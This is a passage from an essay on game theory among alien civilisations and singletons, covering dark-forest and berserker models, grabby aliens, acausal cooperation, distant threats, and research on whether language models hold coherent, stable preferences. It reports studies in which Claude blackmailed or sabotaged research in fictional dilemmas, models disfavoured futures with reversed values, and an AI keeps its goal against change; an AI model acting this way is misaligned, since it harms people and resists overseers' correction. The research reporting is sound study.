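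But A may not be the only hunter nearby. If a hidden witness sees the strike and destroys A with probability w, striking is worth only 99 − 100w. Once w is above 4 per cent, A does better to hide. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) describes two earlier versions of this objection. Yu concluded in 2015 that a civilisation that discovers another should avoid contact instead of attacking. Korhonen argued in 2013 that an attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies, hits and destroys its target and no other civilisation responds. If these four conditions are independent and each is 95 per cent likely to be met, the attacker has a 19 per cent chance of being punished.

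Dam examined sixteen treatments of when to strike first, nine of them about civilisations in space, and found that ten assume a known set of players. Dam's own model drops this assumption. In one example, an agent has found a neighbour that will attack it at every step after the first. The agent has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a step in which it isn't attacked. The neighbour's attacks are 99 per cent likely to destroy the agent, and the agent's own strikes are 90 per cent likely to work. Over three steps, the agent is present at the start of an average of 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing.

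Striking is clearly better if nobody else is involved. But an unseen agent might destroy the neighbour anyway, then help the first agent if it has held back or attack it if it has struck. Dam proves that striking is guaranteed to be better, whatever else the agent believes, only if the agent puts the probability of an unseen agent acting at 44.5 per cent or less. With 200 steps after the first, the limit is 3.9 per cent. Above the limit, whether striking is better depends on what the agent thinks unseen agents would do. The case for collaborating has a similar limit, so the model gives no general argument for peace either.

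These games usually treat each civilisation as one player. This assumption matters for hiding, because a single transmitter can reveal everyone's position. If a civilisation has 1,000 settlements, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of broadcasting in any century, the chance that they all stay silent is 37 per cent over 100 years and about 0.005 per cent over 1,000. The civilisation would need firm control over its members to hide for long.

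However, the dark forest argument doesn't require every civilisation to have such control. Those that lack it reveal themselves and die, so only the quiet ones survive. Kent's *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) similarly suggests that evolution selects for being inconspicuous, whether or not anyone consciously chooses it. Hart's objection then applies instead to the hunters, who have to kill every noisy civilisation before we can see it.

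### Hunters in the dark

A single hostile civilisation could silence the galaxy by building self-copying probes, often called berserkers, that destroy every civilisation they find. IFLScience's *The Berserker Hypothesis* quotes the scientist David Brin's remark that this "need only happen once". Unlike theories that every civilisation hides, this explanation doesn't require all civilisations to behave the same way.

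Sandberg and Armstrong (2013), in *Hunters in the dark*, a poster for the Royal Astronomical Society's National Astronomy Meeting, applied game theory to this scenario. We can roughly calculate how many hunters it might take. Suppose a newcomer has already launched probes, and wherever one goes, an average of 7.4 watching probes are within range of it. If each watcher can detect intruders anywhere in its solar system, this takes about 7.4 watchers per system. If each can detect them up to a parsec (3.3 light-years) away, it takes about 1.8 watchers per cubic parsec, because a sphere of that radius has a volume of about 4.2 cubic parsecs.

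If watchers are scattered at random, the chance that none is in range is

e^(−7.4) ≈ 0.0006,

or about 1 in 1,600. Suppose that any watcher in range destroys the intruder. An intruder that tried to make 1,000 copies of itself would then leave 0.6 survivors on average, and its line would die out. One that tried to make 10,000 would leave about six, and its line would grow.

The hunters wouldn't need much material. At 7.4 watchers per system, a galaxy with 100 billion stars would need 740 billion of them. If each weighed 30 grams, like the small replicators in *Eternity in six hours*, together they would weigh 22 million tonnes, about as much as a rock 260 metres across. But they might have to be much heavier to carry weapons and sensors.

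This calculation gives all the hunting probes the same policy of destroying any intruder within range, so they behave like one agent even if their builders died long ago or never agreed about anything else. This is a reasonable simplification for machines that can check their instructions for copying errors. Over a billion years, though, the hunters might split into lines with different policies. A line that put less effort into watching and more into copying itself could outgrow the others, and the galaxy might then fill with conspicuous probes.

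There is also some evidence that hunting down probes is difficult. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Forgan, which found that predatory probes generally do little to reduce the number of other probes.

The hunters would have an easier task if they attacked young civilisations before they launched anything. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations arise and that the hunters attack each one 100 years after it becomes detectable. Suppose also that nearly all of them are too slow to launch probes by then, but that each has a 0.28 per cent chance of doing so. The probability that the hunters catch every civilisation is

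0.9972¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.06,

so at least one escapes with a probability of about 94 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of catching all 1,000, the hunters would have to attack so early that only about 1 civilisation in 20,000 had already launched.

Distance makes such quick attacks difficult. News of the civilisation has to reach a watcher, and then the weapon has to travel back. Even if the weapon moves at almost the speed of light, an attack within 100 years requires a watcher within 50 light-years.

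Victims are more likely to escape if they are divided. If each civilisation contained ten groups, each with a 0.28 per cent chance of launching within the century, about 28 of the 1,000 civilisations would escape on average instead of three. The hunters could still win if they had enough watchers to destroy the escaped probes, but both defences depend on the hunters following their policy for as long as new civilisations appear.

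### Civilisations that fill the universe

Other models assume that some aliens make no attempt to hide. The physicist S. Jay Olson began to develop one in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014). In it, expanding civilisations appear at random places and grow as spheres. In a later version, *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), Olson describes each scenario with two parameters. One is the speed of expansion, v, which is the same for every civilisation. The other, α, sets how often such civilisations appear in a given volume. A separate function describes how that rate changes over cosmic history.

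The fraction of the universe that they haven't reached is

g = e^(−N),

where N is the average number of expanding civilisations that started early enough and close enough to have reached a typical place. If N is 1, 37 per cent of the universe is still untouched. A civilisation's volume grows with the cube of its speed, so doubling v would raise N from 1 to 8 and leave only 0.03 per cent untouched.

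In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), Olson finds that his models are consistent both with expanding civilisations existing but being unobservable and with none existing. He also lists the assumption of uniform behaviour as a limitation.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) simplifies Olson's approach with a three-parameter model. Its "grabby" aliens expand at a common speed and visibly change the regions they occupy. They keep these regions unless other grabby aliens displace them, and no new grabby civilisation can start there.

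The first is based on the number of "hard steps" in evolution, each so unlikely that it would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life may be one. If a planet needs n hard steps, its chance of completing them by time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 2⁶ = 64 times as likely to complete them.

Hanson and colleagues estimate n from gaps in the Earth's history. If life here has taken n hard steps, the time before the first one and the time left after the last should each average about 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after the Earth became habitable, which suggests 12.5 steps. The Earth will remain suitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years, which suggests 3.9. They use a middle value of 6 for the power in their model and treat anything from 3 to 12 as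 plausible.

With so many hard steps, humanity seems to have arrived very early. Some small stars will last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, and if their planets are habitable, most advanced life should appear far in the future. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that grabby aliens will soon fill the universe and prevent new civilisations from appearing. A civilisation that finds its surroundings empty must therefore have appeared before they arrived.

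The second parameter sets how quickly grabby civilisations appear. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by assuming that humanity's date is typical of the dates when such civilisations begin. They say this assumption is reasonable even if our descendants never become grabby.

Hanson and colleagues estimate the third parameter, speed, from the fact that we see no alien civilisations. If a civilisation starts 1 billion light-years away and expands at 90 per cent of the speed of light, we can see it for about 110 million years before it arrives (ignoring the expansion of space). At half the speed of light, we can see it for a billion years. If many such civilisations exist and we see none, they are probably fast, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

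On these estimates, grabby aliens already control 40–50 per cent of the universe's volume. Each civilisation will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

### Later revisions

Kipping notes that Mills and colleagues challenged the idea of hard steps in 2025. If they are right, the argument from human earliness is much weaker, though aliens might still fill the universe. Kipping's model leaves out hard steps. It has only three parameters: how often a galaxy produces a self-spreading "infection", how fast it travels, and the earliest date one can start. The infection could be a wave of self-copying probes or anything else that spreads and prevents new observers from appearing.

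The results show that very few exceptions would be needed. Infections that could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light would fill half the universe by now if only one galaxy in a million had produced one. At almost the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough.

We could only find ourselves in a part of the universe that no infection had reached, so our existence doesn't by itself tell us how much is full. Kipping also considers the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning about our place in the world that favours hypotheses with more observers like us. Suppose that civilisations like ours become more common in proportion to λ, the rate at which infections start. The number of such civilisations in untouched regions is then proportional to

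λe^(−kλ),

where k depends on the speed and the time available. This is highest when kλ = 1, at which point infections have filled about 63 per cent of the universe. With a much lower rate there would be few civilisations, and with a much higher one infections would leave almost nowhere for them to arise. Kipping treats this as a rough guide, since other rules for reasoning about observers lead to different conclusions.

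### Does expansion require unity?

Neither Olson's model nor the grabby aliens model needs a singleton. Hanson and colleagues argue that individual motives are mostly irrelevant because selection favours whoever expands, as in Hanson's earlier work on settlers. On large scales, many uncoordinated local decisions can add up to steady growth, as when a species spreads into new territory. Some settlers may stop expanding, but without wide coordination they will rarely prevent everyone else from continuing.

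Division may make expansion more likely. Suppose that a civilisation has 100 groups able to launch probes and that each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wanting to. The chance that at least one launches is 99.4 per cent. If a singleton decides for everyone and is as likely to want to launch as any one group, the chance is only 5 per cent.

Whether civilisations are unified affects how many quiet ones we should expect. Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect at least one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if more than 10,000 stay quiet for each one that becomes grabby. If most civilisations contain many groups able to launch their own expansion, a ratio that high is hard to explain unless nearly all civilisations die out or never develop the technology. It would be easier to explain if most formed singletons that chose not to expand.

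The models simplify what happens within each civilisation by giving every frontier the same speed and assuming that expansion never stops for long. Wright and colleagues describe models of settlement within a galaxy in which colonies that have stopped spreading block the others, leaving large regions empty. This matters less if probes can fly past those colonies or travel directly to other galaxies. The simplified models can also leave open whether civilisations fight or make peace when they meet, because the estimates of when and where civilisations start don't depend on it.

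The assumption that expanding civilisations would be visible is more doubtful. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that machines might spread without producing the obvious signs that astronomers look for, such as the capture of a whole galaxy's energy. Hanson and colleagues allow that grabby aliens might change the regions they occupy too subtly for us to have noticed, in which case we can't infer from our empty sky how fast they expand. They suggest that astronomers could look for faint circular borders between occupied and empty regions.

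Quiet expansion would require much more unity than expansion alone. A singleton could order all its settlements to avoid building anything conspicuous. In a divided civilisation, one faction could make the whole civilisation visible by surrounding the stars of its galaxy with solar collectors.

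## Can civilisations that never meet take account of each other?

Trade, war and mergers all need contact, but in a large enough universe most civilisations will be too far apart for even a signal to pass between them. Some writers argue that such civilisations could still cooperate. Each would have to care about what happens in the other's region and believe that the other reasons much as it does.

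### The prisoner's dilemma with a near-copy

The argument begins with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. These are the same payoffs as in a single year of the earlier choice between racing for territory and holding back. Whatever the other does, an agent gets 1 more by defecting, so the standard advice is to defect.

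Now suppose that the other agent is an exact copy in an identical situation, and that both decide deterministically. They will make the same choice, so each will get either 3 or 1. Cooperating then looks more sensible, even though neither agent affects the other. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, called this kind of reasoning "superrationality" in 1983.

With a near-copy, the answer depends on how closely the two choices are linked. Cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other 3. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence will therefore cooperate if doing so raises the probability that the other cooperates by more than a third. Suppose it thinks this probability is 80 per cent if it cooperates and 40 per cent if it defects. Its expected payoffs are

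cooperate: 0.8 × 3 = 2.4

defect: 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2,

so it cooperates. If the second probability were 60 per cent, defecting would bring 2.8, and it would defect.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models reason like this. They told nine models how similar they were to their opponents, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six of the nine always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100.

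The models were worse at judging whether a similarity score meant anything. When Kundu and colleagues gave five of them scores supposedly based on random coin tosses, only two recognised the scores as noise, and even those sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. A civilisation thinking about distant aliens would have no score, and it could easily overestimate how similar the aliens are to itself.

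### Which decision theories accept this?

An agent following evidential decision theory judges each option by what it should expect to happen given that it chooses that option, so it cooperates with a close enough copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. An agent following functional decision theory also cooperates, but because it chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its decision procedure at once. Under causal decision theory, as most philosophers understand it, only the effects of a choice count, so the agent defects even against an exact copy. Some variants of causal decision theory, such as Wolfgang Spohn's, allow cooperation.

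Neal (2026) defends the causal view in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, using Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Neal describes versions that could really happen, in which the predictor relies on statistical patterns and is right fairly often. He argues that you should take both boxes, because nothing you do now can change what is in them, and that you should defect in the prisoner's dilemma for a similar reason.

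He makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, which he thinks would have to simulate your thoughts. You couldn't then tell whether you were the real person or the simulation. Since the simulation's choice determines what goes in the box, causal decision theory also favours taking one box. By the same reasoning, an agent that follows causal decision theory might ignore a distant civilisation that merely resembles it, but not one that it thinks may be simulating it in detail.

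A causal agent that expects someone to copy it tomorrow can also gain by binding itself today to cooperate, since this will cause its copies to cooperate. But this gives it no reason to cooperate with distant civilisations that already exist, because they aren't copies of its future self.

The singleton assumption doesn't settle the dispute. Under it, an agent multiplies utilities by probabilities, but it leaves open whether those probabilities should reflect everything the agent's choice is evidence for or only what the choice would cause. Two singletons with the same goals could therefore treat distant civilisations quite differently.

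### Many weak links

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) applied superrationality to the universe as a whole. The idea is now usually called "evidential cooperation in large worlds". One of his examples, adapted from Hofstadter, has 20 players who can't communicate. Each can either give every other player $2 or take $5 for herself. Each player gets $38 if everyone gives and $5 if everyone takes.

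A player who treats her choice as evidence should give if giving raises every other player's probability of giving by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With a billion players, an increase of about one in 400 million would be enough. Oesterheld thinks the universe probably contains so many reasoning agents that even weak links with a small minority of them would matter. The number of others who take the benefits and give nothing back makes no difference.

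But large numbers also multiply the losses, as Treutlein (2023) shows in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. If you compromise, so will distant agents who share your values and would otherwise have spent everything on them. Suppose compromising takes 1 unit away from an agent's own values and gives 3 to someone else's. If half the agents linked to you have different values, then per linked agent you gain 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from those who differ and lose 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from those who share your values. If only a tenth have different values, you gain 0.3 and lose 0.9, which is a net loss however many agents there are.

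The gains from compromise can shrink quickly as agents expect fewer others to hold different values, even when each agent chooses the best amount to give. Suppose there are two value systems, and the value each gets from an agent is the square root of the resources that agent spends on it. If each agent thinks half of the others hold the other value system, the best compromise gives both about 41 per cent more than they would get by ignoring each other. The gain falls to about 5 per cent if each thinks the share is a quarter, and to 0.6 per cent if each thinks it is a tenth.

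### What would two single rulers trade?

Oesterheld also imagines two universes, each with 100 tons of steel. A queen who wants only paperclips rules one, and a king who wants only staples rules the other. They use the same decision procedure and know about each other, but they have nothing to gain from trade, because every ton of steel the queen turns into staples is a ton she can't turn into paperclips. At best, she can hope that the king will make up the loss.

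These rulers fit the simplified model almost perfectly, with one decision-maker in each universe, full control and a linear goal. These features make them easy to predict but also remove the usual reason to cooperate. They could still gain from cooperating if their resources differed, for example if the queen's steel made better staples and the king's made better paperclips. Oesterheld expects cases with nothing to trade to be rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others and many goals are compatible, such as making a society both happy and virtuous.

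Cooperation also requires each side to care about what happens in the other's region. If the king wanted staples only in his own universe, the queen couldn't help him. She would also have to know what he wanted. A compact goal is easy to serve once you know it, but it may be hard to guess, and making paperclips for someone who wants staples achieves nothing. Oesterheld suggests using what we know about evolution and culture to estimate what other evolved beings value. If their values overlap a lot, a slightly wrong guess would still help some of them.

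The agents then have to settle on the same compromise without communicating. Treutlein shows that to avoid waste they must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, but many sets of weights would leave everyone better off. He suggests a standard solution from bargaining theory as a natural choice, though he finds that groups could sometimes do better by cooperating only among themselves.

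### One policy or many

Suppose a distant civilisation is playing the prisoner's dilemma with ours, and will cooperate only if it expects this to raise our average chance of cooperating by more than about 33 percentage points. It thinks that if it cooperates, any agent here that reasons as it does becomes 50 points more likely to cooperate. If one such agent controls our whole domain, the distant civilisation cooperates. But if our civilisation is divided, it has no single policy for the distant civilisation's choice to be evidence about. If such agents control only half of our resources and the other factions reason in unrelated ways, the average effect is 25 points, so the distant civilisation defects.

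A divided civilisation may still be able to cooperate with distant ones. Oesterheld wrote mainly for individual people, who can act on the argument with whatever they control, and distant agents could choose to promote only the goals of factions that reason this way. But a singleton can commit everything it owns, whereas a faction's rivals might undo its work or take over its resources.

Being easy to model can also make cooperation harder. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting the players' choices tells one player that 18 of the other 19 will take the money. That player's own choice is now almost no evidence of what the others will do, so she takes the money too. If all the players hear similar news, they all reason this way and the prediction comes true. A singleton might have the same effect on outsiders if its goal is so simple that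 they can work out its choice in advance. Oesterheld argues that agents should follow the policy they would have committed to before hearing the news.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers what powerful distant agents might want from newcomers like us. He uses "cosmic host" for the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the scale of everything that exists. Its members might be superintelligences, civilisations that span galaxies, gods, or beings simulating our world. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and therefore contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

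Bostrom argues that the host could influence us even if it cannot reach us. Its members could predict how we will behave and act on that prediction in their own regions. If we care about what happens there, we have a reason to behave as they would like. A member might also care how we behave because it expects other members to respond to how we behave.

He thinks we could also have moral reasons to respect the host's norms. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have a reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to insist on closing it. The host's members might also understand morality better than we do.

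According to Bostrom, the host may prefer newcomers whose goals are easy to satisfy. Most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of 100 galaxies, but an agent whose utility is linear in resources would be indifferent between the two. The single-minded agent of the simplified model may therefore be an unwelcome newcomer, unless the host shares its goal.

Bostrom leaves open how united the host is. Its members might be in conflict or fail to coordinate, they might have independent goals that hardly affect one another, or they might be fully unified. Full unity might come about because advanced societies come to share the same values or because each chooses its policy by modelling the others. Even members in conflict might support a common norm, just as two countries at war might both wish that someone would force them to stop.

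### A ladder of assumptions

The 2026 essay *What can we say about the cosmic host* presents Bostrom's argument as a ladder of assumptions, each depending on the ones before it. For the argument to hold, advanced civilisations must be rational in some useful sense. Some of them must be able to coordinate on a large scale, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Some of these preferences must give us moral or practical reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them.

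Modelling each civilisation as a singleton with a utility function assumes from the start that it is rational. This simplifies the modelling but provides no evidence about real aliens. Animals often do well with simple habits that suit their surroundings, and an alien civilisation could be technically brilliant without reasoning about distant copies of itself.

Unity also solves coordination within each civilisation, but not between civilisations. The essay describes three ways shared norms could form: contact, bargaining over influence, and correlated reasoning. Only correlated reasoning is open to civilisations that never interact, and of the three it depends most on the civilisations being alike. Singletons that each reasoned differently would have no common policy.

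A singleton with a fixed, simple goal may not care about distant regions. The staple-making king might care only about his own universe, and other civilisations might leave strangers alone on principle. Modellers who assume that a singleton does care about distant regions are adding to the singleton assumption.

Unity may even weaken the moral case for obeying the host. The essay distinguishes norms, which hold because many parties expect one another to comply, from rules that a stronger party can impose. We would have a strong practical reason to obey a fully unified host with power over us, but its demands might be closer to domination than to a norm.

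To discover the host's norms, a superintelligence would have to work out which of countless possible goals the host has, even if that goal can be stated in a few words. It might not even be able to establish by reasoning alone that a host exists. *What can we say about the cosmic host* reports early tests in which different families of language models tended towards different attitudes on such questions, and stayed centred on human concerns even when their instructions encouraged a wider view. This is weak evidence against convergence, since these models are far from superintelligent.

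### Threats from distant agents

A distant agent that can predict a civilisation's choices could use those predictions to threaten it. Suppose a singleton wants as little suffering as possible anywhere, and a distant civilisation wants staples. The distant civilisation could resolve to create suffering in its own region unless the singleton fills some of its territory with staples. It can't send a message or see whether the singleton obeys, so the threat works only if the singleton works out that such a civilisation probably exists and the distant civilisation predicts that the singleton will give in.

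If the distant civilisation gains 10 from obedience and loses 1 by carrying out the threat, the threat is worth making when the chance of obedience is above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. A singleton that predictably gives in therefore gives everyone who can model it a reason to threaten it, and predictable refusal removes most of that reason. A singleton that refuses may still be threatened, because the other side might predict wrongly or have committed itself to the threat before making any prediction.

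A divided civilisation may find it harder to refuse a distant civilisation's threat. If factions with a fifth of its resources would give in, the distant civilisation gets 2 from them and spends 1 on carrying out the threat against the rest, so it still gains. But a singleton that adopts the wrong policy puts its whole domain at risk.

If an agent has a simple goal, an attacker knows exactly what would hurt it. If the agent's utility is also linear and has no limits, the attacker can make up for a threat's low probability by threatening a larger loss. A one-in-a-million chance that the threat is real would be enough to make the agent give in if the threatened loss were more than a million times as large as the demand. An agent whose utility has upper and lower limits is harder to exploit this way.

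Treutlein thinks coercion shouldn't matter for evidential cooperation, since nobody makes an explicit threat, but he doesn't rule out that it could. He shows that if agents base their compromise on what each could threaten to do, some can end up worse off than if everyone had pursued their own goals.

The designers of an advanced AI could try to stop it from modelling distant civilisations. It would then be unable to respond to their threats, but it would also miss any chance to cooperate with them. This restriction might be hard to maintain, because an AI trying to explain why we see no aliens would naturally think about what aliens might want.

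## Would a singleton have a simple and stable goal?

A modeller or a distant blackmailer can easily predict a civilisation with one fixed, simple goal. But a civilisation can be unified without having such a goal, as the example of the world republic showed. The usual argument for expecting a superintelligent singleton to have a fixed utility function is that inconsistent choices are wasteful and that an agent with a goal will try to keep it.

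### The argument from consistency

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, or axioms. The axioms apply to preferences over gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes.

- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
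- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. The same goes for any other odds.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse. No outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it would rule out a gamble.

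Many writers argue that an intelligent agent would come to satisfy these axioms because breaking them is wasteful. Take a civilisation that prefers star system A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would give up 1 unit of energy for each improvement. It starts with C and 100 units. A trader offers it B in exchange for C and 1 unit, then A for B and 1 unit, then C for A and 1 unit. The civilisation accepts all three, and now has C again and 97 units. If the trader repeats this cycle, which philosophers call a money pump, the civilisation has 1 unit left after 33 rounds.

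A money pump requires another agent to make the trades, and a singleton without rivals has nobody to exploit it this way. The singleton could still waste energy going round in circles, like Omohundro's driver, but no competitor would overtake it as a result. The pressure to be consistent is therefore weaker for a true singleton than for a civilisation with neighbours.

### Why keep the same goal?

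The second part of the argument is that the agent's goal would be stable. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains this with an AI that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. The AI's only standard for judging the switch is the number of paperclips. Switching would probably mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

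This reasoning applies to complicated goals as well as simple ones. It covers only changes that the agent makes deliberately, not accidental ones such as drift between distant copies.

### Must a rational agent have a utility function?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first part of the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI often cite theorems as proof that any agent without a utility function will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another available one. Thornley finds that none of these theorems proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies the preferences that a utility function can represent, and does not involve traders or losses. "Dutch book" arguments, about sets of bets that guarantee a loss, restrict only an agent's probabilities. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding bad strategies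 with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley thinks an advanced agent might well have incomplete preferences. Someone might be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. If they still can't choose, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. A civilisation might have a similar gap between settling a thousand more galaxies and preserving its oldest culture.

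Agents with gaps can also be money-pumped. The person has the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they have lost a dollar. Thornley answers that they can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. They gave up the egg and the dollar together, so they would refuse the egg alone. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead, this policy prevents all such losses and never requires it to act against its preferences.

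In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave money pumps for all four axioms, including completeness. But as Thornley points out, his pumps for the other three assume completeness. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up essay, makes the disputed claim more precise and proves it is false in general.

Incomplete preferences would make a singleton harder to predict. Whether Thornley's agent accepts the plain egg depends on what it has refused before, so a modeller would have to know its history, and one attraction of the singleton assumption was that the modeller could ignore history.

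Having a utility function doesn't make an agent predictable either, because we can find one for any behaviour. We can assign a utility of 1 to the exact course of events the agent brings about and 0 to every other. A probe that circles the same star forever then counts as a perfect maximiser, and so does the civilisation that lost 99 units of energy to a trader. But we can write down such a function only after the event. The singleton assumption yields predictions because it adds that the function is simple enough to write down beforehand. A better test is therefore whether a function that fits an agent's past choices also predicts new kinds of choice.

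### Do AI systems have coherent preferences?

Researchers have begun to run such tests on language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. Larger models had more consistent preferences and came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices. When answering open questions in their own words, the largest models picked the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

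Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy. They took 100 similar statements and wrote seven versions of each, steadily strengthening the feature that made the outcome attractive. They then had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. A coherent model should never choose a stronger version less often than a weaker one, but on average the models met this condition across all seven versions only 59.5 per cent of the time.

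This is a strict test, because a single small dip counts as a failure. An independent chance of about 8 per cent of a reversal at each of the six steps would be enough to produce the result. So the models had only a rough order of preference. Their consistency also varied by subject. Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning turned on, passed every time on questions about life and species but only 47 per cent of the time on religion. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent, though reasoning before answering helped at all three sizes of GPT-5.4.

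A model's preferences also depend partly on the task it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of outcomes stayed much the same, but exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region a model treated as equal to one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Those rates would matter a lot to anyone trying to bargain with such an agent.

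A preference might also have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions that predicted 94 per cent of seven models' held-out choices. They then set the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was the best. The models did no better for outcomes they ranked high than for outcomes they ranked low in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Simply urging them to do well improved their work in 25. The models wrote worse when the promised outcome was harmful, so they weren't ignoring the promise altogether, though they may not have believed in the sponsor.

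*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes instead of preferences. An agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal should make the same mistake every time, while a confused agent's mistakes should vary. Inconsistency accounted for a larger share of the models' errors the longer they reasoned or acted. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones. Combining several attempts reduced the inconsistency, and a singleton could easily do that for important decisions.

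We have some reason to expect more coherence in future. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, note that developers now train models directly to behave the same way when irrelevant details change, and that long tasks reward a steady response to setbacks. But they cite evidence that models' personas still drift over long sessions. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence with millions of years to examine its own mind, but it suggests that an agent can become very capable, and rank most outcomes consistently, before it has anything like a single compact goal.

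### How far does training shape a model's values?

If the first singleton is an AI, its goal may depend on how people trained it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers that mixed the majority views of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in different proportions. On questions that the training covered, the models favoured the better-represented group's views more strongly than the mixture did.

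The order of training also mattered. A second round of training to imitate example answers could remove an earlier preference if the new examples were roughly balanced. Training on pairs of better and worse answers left much of the old preference in place unless most of the new data favoured the opposite preference. Two developers with the same final data could therefore produce models with different values.

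Teaching a model why it should behave well can be more effective than showing it what to do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail someone or sabotage research. Training it on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations cut its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training it on conversations in which Claude advised people about their own dilemmas worked as well with far less data, and improved its behaviour more widely.

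Other results suggest that a singleton's goal may be hard to choose precisely. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models could learn different values from identical fine-tuning if they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

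Models may come to prefer the values they already have. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which their own preferences had reversed, and larger models rated these futures lower. This fits the paperclip argument, though the models only stated a preference and didn't resist any actual change.

Another of their findings suggests instability. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later closely fit hyperbolic discounting, a pattern also seen in people. In a simple version, an agent divides a reward's value by one plus the number of years until it arrives. It would choose 100 units now over 150 next year, since these are worth 100 and 75 to it. But ten years earlier it would have made the opposite choice, because the rewards were then worth about 9 and 12.5. A civilisation that discounted this way would keep abandoning its long-term plans unless it found a way to commit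 itself to them.

### Simple, complex and composite goals

A complex goal, unlike the paperclip machine's, has many interacting parts, as most people's values do. Developers currently aim for something complex. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on a "constitution" that describes the values and character it should have and explains why. A singleton that grew out of such a system might pursue quite different aims in different situations without being inconsistent.

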